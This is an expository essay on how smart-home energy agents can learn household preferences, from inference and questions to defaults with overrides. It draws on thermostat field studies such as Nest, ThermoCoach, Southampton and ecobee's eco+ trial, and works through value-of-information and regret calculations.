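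The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would steer around a pot of gold as well as lava. One remedy is to collect more requests. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate objective for each of several environments and treats them as evidence about a single true objective. A resident could similarly describe a good day in January, in July and when guests are staying, which seems easier than writing one rule for the whole year.

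### Why an unbroken vase is evidence

A home may contain information about its occupants' preferences even if the agent has never watched anyone in it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that arrives in a room with a vase in the middle. Its owner, Alice, asks it to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

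An intact vase in a busy room can be strong evidence that its owner is careful. In an invented example, a careless owner breaks the vase on 5% of days and a careful owner on 0.1%. The probability that the vase survives 60 days is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, with the careless owner and about 94% with the careful one, so an intact vase is about 20 times as likely with the careful owner. If the vase stands in a corner that nobody passes, it survives either way and provides almost no evidence.

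The robot has only the final state, so Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_pasts p(s₋T) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds, and θ is the set of weights Alice puts on features such as broken vases. Each past is a sequence of T steps that ends in s₀. p(s₋T) is the probability of its starting state, π is the probability that someone with weights θ would take each action, and P is the probability that the action leads to the next state. π follows the same noisy-choice rule as above. The robot searches for the θ that makes s₀ most likely, then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice stated, with a number λ setting the balance between them.

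They compared this method with following instructions literally, penalizing any difference from the features the robot first saw, and relative reachability, the penalty on making states harder to reach. There were five test rooms, one of them with two versions of the task:

| Test room | Instructions only | Penalty on differences | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
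| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
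| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy-train room, the robot that penalized differences broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery room, the robot using inference found one battery missing and the train running, and concluded that Alice wanted to keep the train running even if that used up a battery. Both penalties treated using a battery as damage.

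Alice would never have gone near the far-away vase, so finding it intact told the robot nothing about her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. When it treated every starting position as possible, some of her possible routes passed the vase, so the intact vase was evidence about her preferences and the robot avoided breaking it.

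The inference also depends on the time horizon T, the number of steps the robot assumes Alice has already taken. If it assumes only one or two, almost any goal could explain them. Assuming too long a history is safer for avoiding damage, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it distorts the robot's estimate of her positive goals, because two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that Alice hardly wants apples.

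Two assumptions are harder to satisfy at home. The robot must already know how the world behaves, or it can't separate what people did from what would have happened anyway. A bedroom at 19 °C is evidence that someone heated it if the night is freezing, but tells us very little on a mild day. The designer must also list the relevant features in advance. The robot inferred that broken vases were bad, but the designer had to include "number of broken vases" as a feature. If nobody includes noise, the agent can't infer that the household wants quiet. The method still reduces the designer's work, because they only have to list what might matter, not decide what does.

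Inferring preferences from a home's current state also assumes that people have arranged it as they like it. That seems fair for vases but less so for thermostats. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) describes a study in which 16 people with ordinary thermostats kept diaries. One man never worked out what the programming button did and often waited up to two hours for his home to cool. A woman forgot to turn the heating back up from 64 °F to 70 °F (18 °C to 21 °C) and noticed only after her husband mentioned the cold two days in a row. An agent installed that week could have recorded 64 °F as the couple's preference.

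### Beyond the grid worlds

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to work backwards, guessing which action and earlier state probably came before the current state. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, their system learned to balance it fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell over.

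A much simpler method, which rewarded the agent for staying close to the observed state, sometimes worked better. Given one snapshot of the cheetah running backwards, it scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for the full method and 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. On a pole-balancing task, however, the simple method scored 6 out of 1,000 and the full method scored 303. Copying the observed state is enough when the goal is obvious from it, but otherwise it helps to reconstruct the past.

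Lindner and colleagues add that a messy room may only show that its owner is too busy to clean. They also assume that one person shaped the environment, although most homes reflect the actions of several people who interfere with one another. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who share an agent but want different things may have a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

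Tidying robots are the closest practical successors. In the tests in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot decides where to put new items based on where the user put things before and what is already on the shelves. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that identify who owns an object by observing who carries it. Preferences are easier to infer from where objects are placed than from room temperature, because someone who puts the cereal on a particular shelf has usually chosen that shelf, while the temperature of a room depends on the weather, the building and the last person to adjust the thermostat.

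In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home* (2014), an early application to the smart home, a robot learned a preliminary reward function from 49 observations collected in one day. This result may depend heavily on the set-up, because the operator the robot observed was deliberately choosing actions to maximize comfort. Real residents also act out of habit, to save money, or because a guest is staying.

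### The Nest thermostat

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011 for $249, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a heating and cooling schedule from about a week of the residents' adjustments and kept revising it as they made more. It also used a motion sensor to infer whether anyone was home, and after about two hours without movement it switched to an energy-saving temperature.

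*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports interviews with 23 people in 19 households, ten of which also kept diaries for three weeks. Most participants liked the thermostat, mainly for its design and phone app, but the learning was less successful. When one man's pregnant daughter visited and disliked the heat, the family turned the temperature down. The thermostat treated this as a new routine and repeated it. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," the man said. He had been satisfied six months earlier but was now thinking of removing the device.

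The Nest had detected the adjustment correctly but had no information about the reason for it, which determined whether the change should last for a weekend or for good. Yang and Newman found other cases where behaviour did not reveal intent. One man working at home found the room at about 80 °F (27 °C) because the thermostat had classified the house as empty. He switched off the feature that did this, but still walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours to make sure. A week later, he found that the air conditioner had been cooling an empty house all day. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because the thermostat failed to register that they had left.

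People also adapted to the device. After a week of playful adjustments, one participant looked at the schedule the Nest had learned, called it "crazy" and erased it. He then limited himself to three changes a day. Assistance games predict this kind of teaching, but the Nest had no model of people as teachers. Another participant entered his schedule by hand so that the Nest wouldn't learn from relatives who, in his view, set the temperature needlessly high or low. The participants who were happiest with the learning tended to keep regular hours or steady temperatures, so inference seems to have worked best in the homes that had the least need for it.

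Learning from adjustments also worked against one of the household's stated goals. Most participants expected the Nest to save energy, but people tend to adjust a thermostat when they are uncomfortable, so the adjustments were mostly evidence about comfort. One man found that his house stayed warm longer than if he had set everything himself.

Yang and colleagues went back after the devices had been in use for 12 to 21 months and interviewed 15 people from nine of the households. Most now used the Nest like a regular thermostat, and many couldn't remember when they had last checked the schedule. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four of the nine households were surprised. One man normally let his house reach 85 °F (29 °C) when it was empty, but he had never changed an "away" setting of 80 °F, so his air conditioner had been running through weekends when he was away. A woman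 believed that the Nest had learned what temperature her family liked at each time of day, but one of her two thermostats had no schedule. People were making fewer corrections even though errors remained, so the lack of complaints was poor evidence that the device had learned correctly.

These were early adopters, mostly men who worked with technology, using the first version of one product. A better device could also take account of humidity, sunlight and who is at home. Yang and Newman doubt this would close the gap, since some behaviour is unpredictable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest letting residents flag an adjustment as an exception the thermostat shouldn't learn from, but acknowledge that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception.

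### What language models add

The Nest had to learn everything from a dial and a motion sensor. A large language model starts with a lot of general knowledge about what people usually want, including that babies sleep in the afternoon and that a pregnant guest may find the heat hard to bear. This addresses the problem of the far-away vase, because the model can predict that people in the house would like the vase intact even if none of them has ever had to avoid it.

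Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, built an agent called IoTGPT that combines this general knowledge with records of a particular household. When asked to prepare the bedroom for sleep, it first uses the model's common knowledge to propose steps, such as adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the light. It then writes the device commands with the settings left blank and fills them in from a table of the user's preferences for temperature, brightness, noise, humidity, air quality and security, with separate tables for contexts such as sleeping or exercising. If the records don't cover a setting, it uses a cautious default and marks it for the user to review.

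Storing preferences as conditions, such as "cool", lets the agent apply them to new devices. If it has learned from someone's air conditioner use that they like a cool bedroom, it can use a fan to cool the bedroom in a home without an air conditioner. Fifteen participants rated the agent on eight requests in two simulated homes. In the first home, its choice of devices scored 6.28 out of 7 for matching the preferences, compared with 3.52 and 2.44 for two earlier language-model agents. In the second, which had different devices, it scored 5.63.

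But the preferences came from synthetic data, because collecting a history from each participant would have taken too long. Yu and colleagues had a language model generate 100 device records, extracted a preference table from them, and explained the table to the participants. The ratings therefore show that people thought the agent followed a written table well, but not that it could discover what a real household wants.

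IoTGPT also has trouble when a user wants a room both cool and quiet. It turns on the air conditioner because its device descriptions leave out side effects such as noise. Its preference table already records that the user likes quiet, but the agent doesn't know that the air conditioner is noisy, and it couldn't learn this by watching the user. Even if it knew, a table that lists "low" for both temperature and noise would not show which the user would give up first. A record of the nights when the user switched the air conditioner off and put up with the heat might show this.

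IoTGPT is also limited because it infers context only from the wording of the request. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent could analyse images from a home camera to tell whether someone is resting or exercising. That would help with some of the Nest's mistakes, but many people would object to a camera in the bedroom, so an agent that watches residents to learn their unstated preferences may violate an unstated preference not to be watched.

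### Average preferences and this household

General knowledge describes people on average, and every household differs from the average in some way. *TidyBot* (2023) raises this objection to earlier tidying robots, which predicted where objects generally go in a house even though people differ widely in where they want them. Comfort controllers also have this problem. According to *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026), most of those based on reinforcement learning rely on population-level models, simplified labels or simulated buildings, which limits how well they can adapt to individuals. On the hot afternoon, the 2 °C compromise leaves every heat-sensitive household worse off.

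An average is only a starting point, and the agent can correct it as it learns about the household. Some preferences also vary much less than others. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) separates four reasons for where people put things: the item fits the space, it is easy to reach, it belongs with related items, or people would expect to find it there. A language model can probably supply common expectations, but the agent has to learn from this household's behaviour what its members like to keep within reach. Likewise, the agent has to learn the right bedroom temperature, but hardly anyone wants a loud machine running outside the bedroom at 3 a.m., so it can safely assume this household doesn't until it learns otherwise.

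This works well for preferences that are stable and show up often. It works less well for the pregnant daughter, and learning can even make the outcome worse for her. Suppose her parents tolerate heat well, and the agent once saw them raise the setpoint by 4 °C on a hot afternoon. Under the noisy-choice rule, that one observation cuts the agent's estimate of the chance that a resident is heat-sensitive from 20% to less than 0.1%. When the daughter arrives, the agent raises the setpoint by 4 °C, at a net cost of $3.40. An agent with only the population average would have raised it by 2 °C, at a net cost of $0.40. The first agent would also choose 2 °C if it allowed for a 5% chance on any given day that somebody heat-sensitive is visiting. It would have to know about the visit to leave the setpoint alone that afternoon.

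## The case for asking the household

The pregnant daughter's parents could have told the agent about her in one sentence if it had asked, "Is anyone staying this week who minds the heat?" Answering takes a few seconds, and the agent could then account for her even on days when she is too polite to touch the thermostat.

An agent can't learn from people's behaviour what they think of options they never had. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) gives the example of a resident who is asleep when electricity gets cheaper. She couldn't respond to the price without an agent, so her past behaviour doesn't show whether she would have wanted to. Most households have also never precooled their homes, so an agent that starts doing this has almost no past behaviour to learn from.

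Asking also leaves the decision with the residents, which might reassure customers who don't want someone else controlling their things.

### What an answer is worth

On the hot afternoon, an agent that doesn't know who is at home does best with a 2 °C rise, which has an expected net value of $0.432. If it knew the household's comfort cost w, it would choose 4 °C for a tolerant household, worth $0.76, and no change for a heat-sensitive one, worth $0. Before it hears the answer, the agent can therefore expect

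0.8 × $0.76 + 0.2 × $0 = $0.608

The value of information is the expected gain from learning a preference before acting, which here is $0.608 − $0.432 = $0.176, or about 18 cents. Roughly 10 cents of this comes from tolerant households, which save more money, and 8 cents from heat-sensitive ones, which avoid an uncomfortable afternoon.

The agent should weigh this benefit against the bother cost, the dollar value of the burden a question puts on a resident. If that is 50 cents, asking isn't worthwhile for a single afternoon, when the answer is worth only $0.176. But people's tolerance for heat usually stays the same for longer than that. If the summer has 60 such afternoons and the answer stays true, it is worth 60 × $0.176 = $10.56, so the agent should ask once, at the start of the summer. Asking on every one of those days would impose $30 of bother for the same $10.56. One way to ask is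 a comfort slider that residents set once, like the one in eco+, the thermostat feature studied in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025).

The same arithmetic shows which questions to skip. If running the dishwasher at 3 a.m. saves one cent per cycle, learning whether anyone minds the noise can't be worth more than that, so the agent should leave the schedule unchanged and not ask.

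### Regret

These sums depend on the 20% chance that someone at home is heat-sensitive, and a designer may have no reliable figure for that chance. Regret is the difference in value between an action and the best action given the household's true preferences. For a tolerant household, the best action is worth $0.76 and a 2 °C rise is worth $0.64, so the rise has a regret of $0.12.

| Rise in setpoint | Regret if w = $0.04 | Regret if w = $0.30 | Worst regret |
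|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | $0.76 | $0 | $0.76 |
| 2 °C | $0.12 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 4 °C | $0 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

An agent that minimizes its worst-case regret also picks 2 °C, but without using probabilities. It doesn't need a baseline either, because it compares each action with the best one for the same household. At the 80/20 odds, the expected regret of a 2 °C rise is 0.8 × $0.12 + 0.2 × $0.40 = $0.176. This equals the value of information, because a perfect answer would remove all of the regret.

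The drawback is that a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. If the designer adds a very frail resident, with w at $2, a 2 °C rise would have a worst regret of $7.20, and the agent would leave the setpoint unchanged in every home, however rare such residents are. A question that rules out this case then becomes much more valuable.

### Which things may the agent change?

An agent can also choose which questions to ask by minimizing regret. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider an agent that is unsure which features of its surroundings it may alter. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the method, the agent first looks for a plan that alters none of the uncertain features. If it finds no such plan, it asks a person about a limited number of them, chosen to minimize regret, and then plans again.

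An energy agent can always leave the house as it is, so its questions would have to be about changes that could save money. Suppose the agent could save 80 cents a day by letting the living room warm up, 60 cents by charging the car after midnight and one cent by delaying the dishwasher, but doesn't have permission for any of these. If it asks only about the living room, it can miss at most 61 cents a day, which happens if the household would have allowed the other two changes. If it asks only about the car, it can miss 81 cents, and if it asks only about the dishwasher, $1.40. It should therefore ask about the living room first. Once it has also asked about the car, it can miss at most one cent a day, so it can stop asking.

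The agent leaves anything it lacks permission to change as it is, so it doesn't need to know why a feature matters. But the 2018 method covers only side effects that are irreversible, avoidable and certain to follow from an action. With the method in a 2020 sequel, the agent can detect that a side effect is unavoidable, but it then stops working. If any cooling makes some noise, an agent that had to keep the bedroom silent would never cool it, even though the residents might gladly accept a quiet hum.

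### Feedback with degrees

Most side effects are acceptable in small amounts, which a yes-or-no answer can't express. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) instead use feedback on how severe each side effect is. Their agent starts with no knowledge of side effects and learns a penalty for them from this feedback. It still puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within a fixed slack, the amount of task performance it may give up.

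On the hot afternoon, the agent can save at most $1.40, and choosing 2 °C instead of 4 °C gives up $0.60 of that. With a slack of $0.50, the agent must stay at 4 °C however bad the feedback about the nursery is. For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues call the approach unsuitable for side effects that threaten safety.

People can give feedback in several forms, and Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent choose which to request. In a home, it could ask residents to approve or reject an action, say how bad a rejected action would be, pick the better of two actions, or watch the agent and correct it. The agent gives each form a score:

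score = ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / (n + ε))

Here ψ is the probability that the person will reply in that form, and C is the effort the reply takes. V is the mismatch that remained between the feedback and the agent's learned model after the agent last used this form. The first part of the score is therefore higher for feedback that is likely to arrive, easy to give and easy to learn from. The second part is higher for forms the agent has rarely received. In that part, t is the number of rounds of questions, n is the number of times this form has arrived, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

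The agent also groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on a hard floor, and asks mainly about the groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions.

In four simulated worlds, this method did about as well as other ways of choosing questions, or better. When the agent used only one form of feedback, it learned fastest from corrections, but these require somebody to watch it constantly. Learning from approval took many more questions. Avoiding side effects also made the agent less efficient at its task. In a city-navigation world, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36 for an agent that ignored side effects and 49 for one using this method. It was 51 for an agent that knew every penalty in advance, so the increase seems to come from the detours and not from poor learning.

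The method assumes that any feedback is immediate and accurate, which is optimistic for a busy family. Mixing several forms of feedback has some support from real users. Anand and Saisubramanian report that people in a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein were generally willing to give feedback in more than one form.

### Half-hourly prices in Southampton

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) compared stated and learned preferences in real homes. For four weeks in February and March 2015, 30 UK households heated their homes at prices that changed every 30 minutes and ranged from 5p to 35p. The researchers gave each household a £100 budget, deducted its heating costs, and let it keep the rest.

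Ten households had a manual thermostat with four sliders, one for the temperature they wanted at each price level. The researchers made the four settings fall on a straight line, so each household in effect stated how warm it wanted the house when energy was cheap and how much warmth it would give up as the price rose.

The other 20 households had learning thermostats that set the sliders for them. The thermostats used an algorithm from Shann and Seuken's *An Active Learning Approach to Home Heating in the Smart Grid* to learn from the temperatures residents entered and the price at the time. In ten homes, the thermostat treated each entry as imprecise evidence of what the resident wanted and immediately switched to the temperature its updated model recommended, so residents sometimes had to press a button several times to move the setpoint by half a degree. In the other ten, it held the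 temperature the resident had entered for an hour before returning to the learned setting.

All three designs had a boost button, which turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the thermostat learned. The button let residents mark an exception, as Yang and Newman had suggested after studying the Nest. Some participants used it on cold mornings.

Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs in temperatures, savings or response to prices. Households spent an average of £55 with the manual thermostat, £55 with the first learning design and £30 with the second. Spending varied widely within each group of ten homes, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The interviews are more informative. All 26 households interviewed were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf.

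Two people using the first learning design complained about the temperatures the algorithm chose. One came home to a house that was far too warm, and the other wanted it cooler at night. The algorithm considered only the price, while residents also cared about the weather, who was at home, and whether they were showering or cooking. One question about bedtime would have revealed the second person's preference in advance.

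*Save Money or Feel Cozy?* (Shann, Alan and colleagues, 2017) probably describes the same trial. The same five researchers wrote both papers, and a University of Zurich talk announcement mentions plans to test this thermostat in a field experiment. Counting the papers as two independent results would be a mistake.

### Schedules that residents approve

ThermoCoach proposed thermostat schedules that residents could accept, edit or ignore. It was part of a 12-week trial in the summer of 2014. For *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues interviewed the residents of 36 homes in the trial, all of which had Nest thermostats. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used its automatic features, and 13 homes received ThermoCoach's proposals.

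For six weeks, ThermoCoach recorded when people were at home. It then emailed each household three new schedules next to its current one, with estimated savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a short comfort forecast, from "barely change" to "will decrease". Residents could activate a schedule with one click.

The coached homes saved 4.7% more energy than those with manual programming and 12.4% more than those with automation. Yang and colleagues give these figures without an error range. With only 13 coached homes, a few unusual households could account for much of the 4.7%. The comparison with automation is more convincing because the gap is larger, but it covers only one early product, the Nest.

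The evidence that the proposals changed people's schedules is better. At the start, 15 of the 36 homes kept one temperature all the time. The six that received proposals all added setbacks, and none of the other nine did. If the proposals had no effect and six of the 15 were going to add setbacks anyway, the chance that these would be exactly the six that received proposals is 1 in 5,005.

One resident, Jim (Yang and colleagues use pseudonyms), had grown up believing that keeping a constant temperature was most efficient. An agent that inferred his preferences from his thermostat would have concluded that he wanted about 76 °F (24 °C) around the clock. When ThermoCoach showed him alternatives, he tried the mildest and was willing to experiment further. Amy also chose the mildest option, because her injured husband was at home for the summer. She knew this was temporary, but an agent observing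 the house would have had to guess.

### The cost of interruptions

Five of the 13 coached households adopted nothing. One participant said she could rarely find half an hour to set a new schedule, and another didn't remember receiving the email. If one email every few months is too much for some people, an agent that asks about every nursery, dishwasher and hot bath will soon lose their attention.

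Researchers have tried to include this cost in the agent's calculations. Le, Tabakhi and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Elicitation with Interdependency and User Bother Cost*, use an earlier model by Fleming, which first adds up the questions so far:

b = Σ c(q) × βᵉ

c(q) is the effort of answering question q, e is how long ago the agent asked it, and β is a number of at most 1 that makes older questions count for less. The total bother cost is then

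B = (10 − g) + (1 − αᵇ) / (1 − α), with α = 1.26 − 0.05g

where g is the resident's willingness to answer, from 0 to 10. With c at 1, the first question costs a fully willing resident 1 unit of bother and a fully unwilling one 11. After ten questions in a row, with β at 0.95, the totals are about 3.7 and 30.7. Each further question bothers the willing resident less and the unwilling one more.

Le and colleagues limit how much the agent can bother the household and have it choose the most useful questions within that limit. They also reduce the number of questions by using each answer to infer other preferences. Their program stores preferences in a grid with one row per device and one column per hour, and it estimates empty cells from similar rows. For example, if someone wants one living-room lamp on at seven, they probably want the other one on too.

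In tests with 55 devices, the method estimated preferences more accurately than asking random questions did. Some of these tests used data from nine devices in one real house, but Le and colleagues derived the "true" preferences from when the devices were on. The results therefore don't show whether questions can uncover preferences that people's behaviour doesn't reveal.

A simpler remedy is a quota. Shann and Seuken let the agent ask one question a day, about what temperature the resident wants right now at the current price. The agent repeatedly compares asking now with waiting for a price at which the answer would be more useful. In 30-day simulations, choosing the moment that minimized the resident's expected losses worked better than choosing the one that provided the most information, mainly because the second rule ignored losses during the rest of the day. *Interactive Scheduling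 of Appliance Usage in the Home* (Truong, 2016) describes a system that learns when to stop asking. It achieved up to 35% more savings than rival methods while bothering residents less.

Perrault and Boutilier apply the value-of-information rule, so their agent asks a question only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of asking. They simulated 1,000 hours of heating and cooling with weather data and electricity prices from Austin, Texas. The selective agent asked about 180 questions at a total bother cost of $58, compared with $348 for an agent that asked every hour. After subtracting these costs, the selective agent was worth $892 to the resident, the one that always asked was worth $664, and one that did nothing was worth $514.

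Even so, 180 questions in six weeks is more than four a day, which few families would put up with. The agent asked so many because each question was assumed to cost only 32 cents on average. If each interruption cost several dollars, the same rule would produce far fewer questions. The method therefore seems sound, but someone has to find out what an interruption actually costs, which varies between residents.

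### Answers that turn out to be wrong

People are often poor at predicting what they will mind. In the Southampton trial, one woman with a manual thermostat found her house freezing and thought the heating had broken. The price had reached 35p, and the thermostat had lowered the temperature as far as her own settings allowed. She then raised the lowest setting. Alan and colleagues report that participants generally found their limits by trial and error.

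Mistakes like this greatly reduce the value of asking. Suppose residents on the hot afternoon describe their tolerance correctly 90% of the time. If they say "we're fine with heat", there is still a 2.7% chance that someone is heat-sensitive and would be miserable after a 4 °C rise. The value of the question falls from 18 cents to about 5 cents. If answers are right only 80% of the time, the value is zero, because the agent should choose 2 °C after either answer.

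Perrault and Boutilier suggest asking about conditions the resident is experiencing or has just experienced. In their model, questions further from recent experience are harder to answer and get less accurate answers. An agent following this advice would wait until the first warm afternoon to ask how much the household would need to save to accept another degree for an hour, rather than asking in April about heat in July. Their agent asked more questions when the simulated weather switched from winter to summer, but not when winter returned, because it already had the relevant answers.

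The agent may have to make the house warm before it can ask a good question about warmth. A single 2 °C trial costs a heat-sensitive household $0.40, which is small compared with the $10.56 a reliable answer is worth over a summer. A 4 °C trial costs $3.40 and could be dangerous for someone who is ill. The agent should therefore ask about health before it experiments, and start with small changes.

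Approval can also be less informed than it looks. Liz, a ThermoCoach participant, accepted a schedule with a setback to 83 °F (28 °C). Whenever she saw that number on the thermostat, she turned it down, but she never thought to check the schedule. She later suggested that the system should detect repeated corrections and propose a cooler setting. Her idea combines asking with inference. The agent treats an answer as good evidence, but keeps comparing it with what people do and asks again when the two differ.

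### Questions the agent doesn't know to ask

A value-of-information calculation covers only the possibilities in the agent's model. If the model has no term for noise, the agent calculates that a question about noise is worth nothing, even in a house where the dishwasher wakes the baby every night. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method has the same limit, because the agent can lock only the features it represents. Asking works least well for preferences that neither the agent nor the household has thought of, which is where the household most needs help.

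An open question, such as "Is there anything I should be careful about?", doesn't require the agent to know in advance what to ask about. But residents find it hard to list their habits. Showing them a specific plan probably works better, because they can picture it and object. ThermoCoach proposed 87 °F (31 °C) during the day for a home with rabbits, which their owner, Laura, considered far too hot. In another household, Emma refused a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flashes. The system's model included neither pets nor hot flashes, but both households avoided the problem because the system asked before acting. A language-model agent could describe such plans in everyday words, provided it asks when a request is ambiguous.

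A system can also ask new households about things that earlier ones objected to. Yang and colleagues recommend that future systems ask about pets and sleep from the start, and 25 of the 36 homes in their study had pets. A company that serves millions of homes could collect a much longer list of questions and ask each household only those likely to matter there.

A proposal still prevents a problem only if the person reading it thinks of that problem. Nora's household knew about her fish when they approved a new schedule with a thermostat setback, but some time later she noticed that the tank seemed to be doing badly.

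## The case for acting by default and letting people override

A problem can get past approval, as it did with Nora's fish, so an agent might as well skip approval, start from a reasonable setting, and let people change that setting when something bothers them.

Most people will never configure an energy agent, however good its questions are. If the agent lets the home get a degree warmer without asking, most of them will hardly mind, and anyone who does can turn the dial. Asking first interrupts every household, including the many that don't care about the answer, whereas acting by default takes effort only from those who object. Those people are also reacting to heat they can feel, so they don't have to predict what they will mind.

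### What an override is worth

Suppose that on the hot afternoon the agent raises the setpoint by 4 °C, and that a heat-sensitive household can cancel the change at once for ten cents' worth of trouble. Tolerant households keep their $0.76, and heat-sensitive ones lose $0.10 instead of $3.40. The expected net value is

0.8 × $0.76 − 0.2 × $0.10 = $0.588

This is well above the $0.432 expected from a 2 °C rise with no override, and close to the $0.608 expected if the agent knew the household's preferences.

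Not everyone who minds will override, though. Let q be the probability that a heat-sensitive household does. The two rises are then worth

- 4 °C: −$0.072 + $0.66q
- 2 °C: $0.432 + $0.06q

The 4 °C rise is better than the 2 °C rise only if q, the share of heat-sensitive households that override, is above 0.84. If half of them override, the 4 °C rise is worth $0.26 and the 2 °C rise $0.46. An agent should therefore make a large change by default only if nearly everyone who minds it will cancel it.

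### How eco+ works

The thermostat maker ecobee introduced eco+, a set of energy-saving features, in 2019. Blonz and colleagues write that its feature for time-of-use prices combines precooling with a setback of 1 to 4 °F (0.6 to 2.2 °C). If a family has programmed 72 °F for the afternoon, eco+ may set the thermostat to between 73 and 76 °F.

A slider controls the size of both changes, from 1 (no change) to 5 (the largest). It starts at 4, so someone who taps through the setup screens gets the second-strongest setting. Residents can move the slider at any time, or override the feature for a single afternoon by changing the temperature.

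The price feature doesn't start entirely by itself. A household has to enrol in eco+ and then enter its electricity company and tariff.

### The Ontario experiment

Ontario is a good place to test such a feature, because more than 90% of households there already pay time-of-use prices. Blonz and colleagues couldn't force anyone to use eco+, so they randomized the invitation. On 6 August 2019, ecobee used emails and app notifications to encourage a random group of its customers to enrol, and sent nothing to a control group. The analysis covers 2,133 thermostats with motion-sensor data, 1,319 of them in the invited group. All the owners had agreed earlier to share data for research, but didn't know about the experiment.

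About 80% of the invited households enrolled, but only 367 of the 1,319 had the price feature running. Most of the others who enrolled skipped the questions about their electricity company and tariff, or gave answers that left the feature off. This is good evidence that people won't configure much, even after they enroll.

During the peak period, from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., air-conditioning compressors in the invited group ran 1.73 fewer minutes per hour than they would have without the invitation. The feature was active in about 24% of those homes over the weeks studied, and in almost none of the control homes. Dividing 1.73 by 0.24 gives the effect per user, a reduction of a little over 7 minutes an hour. Over the six-hour peak, this cut running time by about 44 minutes, or 88% of the usual total.

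Users saved C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day, depending on how efficient their air conditioners were. Over the 93 summer weekdays hot enough for the feature to run, this adds up to between C$20 and C$27.

Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the indoor temperature and the household's average setpoint for the same hour and weekday in July, before the invitations. They counted only hours when a sensor detected motion. The feature raised setpoints by an average of 1.68 °F at peak but widened this gap by only 0.20 °F, or 0.25 °F using the largest gap within each hour. Rooms took about three hours to warm up, and many were empty.

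Residents overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days, and on just over 6% of days above 80 °F (27 °C). When they did, they cancelled eco+'s whole effect on the setpoint. Few gave up on eco+. Of 1,151 enrolled households, 72% left the slider where they had first set it, and 7% later turned it down to 1. Another 100 had chosen 1 during setup.

These results support small default adjustments. The largest setback eco+ makes is about the same as the 2 °C rise in the worked example, so the experiment can't show that people would accept a 4 °C rise as readily.

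### Who felt the heat

Blonz and colleagues also split the homes into thirds by how much motion the sensors detected during peak hours in July. All three groups cut their cooling by similar amounts. Only the third that was most often at home had a measurable increase in discomfort, of 0.5 to 0.6 °F on average between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. They call the result a win-win for the other two thirds, since those households saved money without feeling any warmer.

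They acknowledge that this is partly built into the measure, which records no discomfort in an empty house at any temperature. Still, letting an empty house warm up is usually harmless unless animals such as rabbits are inside.

But few homes were near the average of 0.20 °F. Most had no added discomfort, and those occupied all day had two or three times the average. These homes probably have a disproportionate share of babies, retired people and people who are ill. Motion sensors may also miss someone lying still in bed, so the discomfort figure could be too low for these residents.

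Averaging over days also hides how unevenly discomfort is spread. A home that is 2 °C too warm one day a week has the same average as one that is about 0.3 °C too warm every day. At the heat-sensitive household's w of $0.30, the lost comfort is worth about 2 cents a day in the steady home and about 17 cents a day in the uneven one. The larger loss would cancel most of what eco+ saves.

### Is it more than inertia?

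People often stay with a default because changing it takes effort or never occurs to them. Blonz and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain their results. They point out that overriding can't be very hard, since 1,649 of the 2,133 households did it at some point. The temperature gap also climbed sharply in the minutes before an override, so people seem to override when they are uncomfortable. Of the 318 households that moved the slider, 45% moved it up, giving the algorithm more control after they had lived with it.

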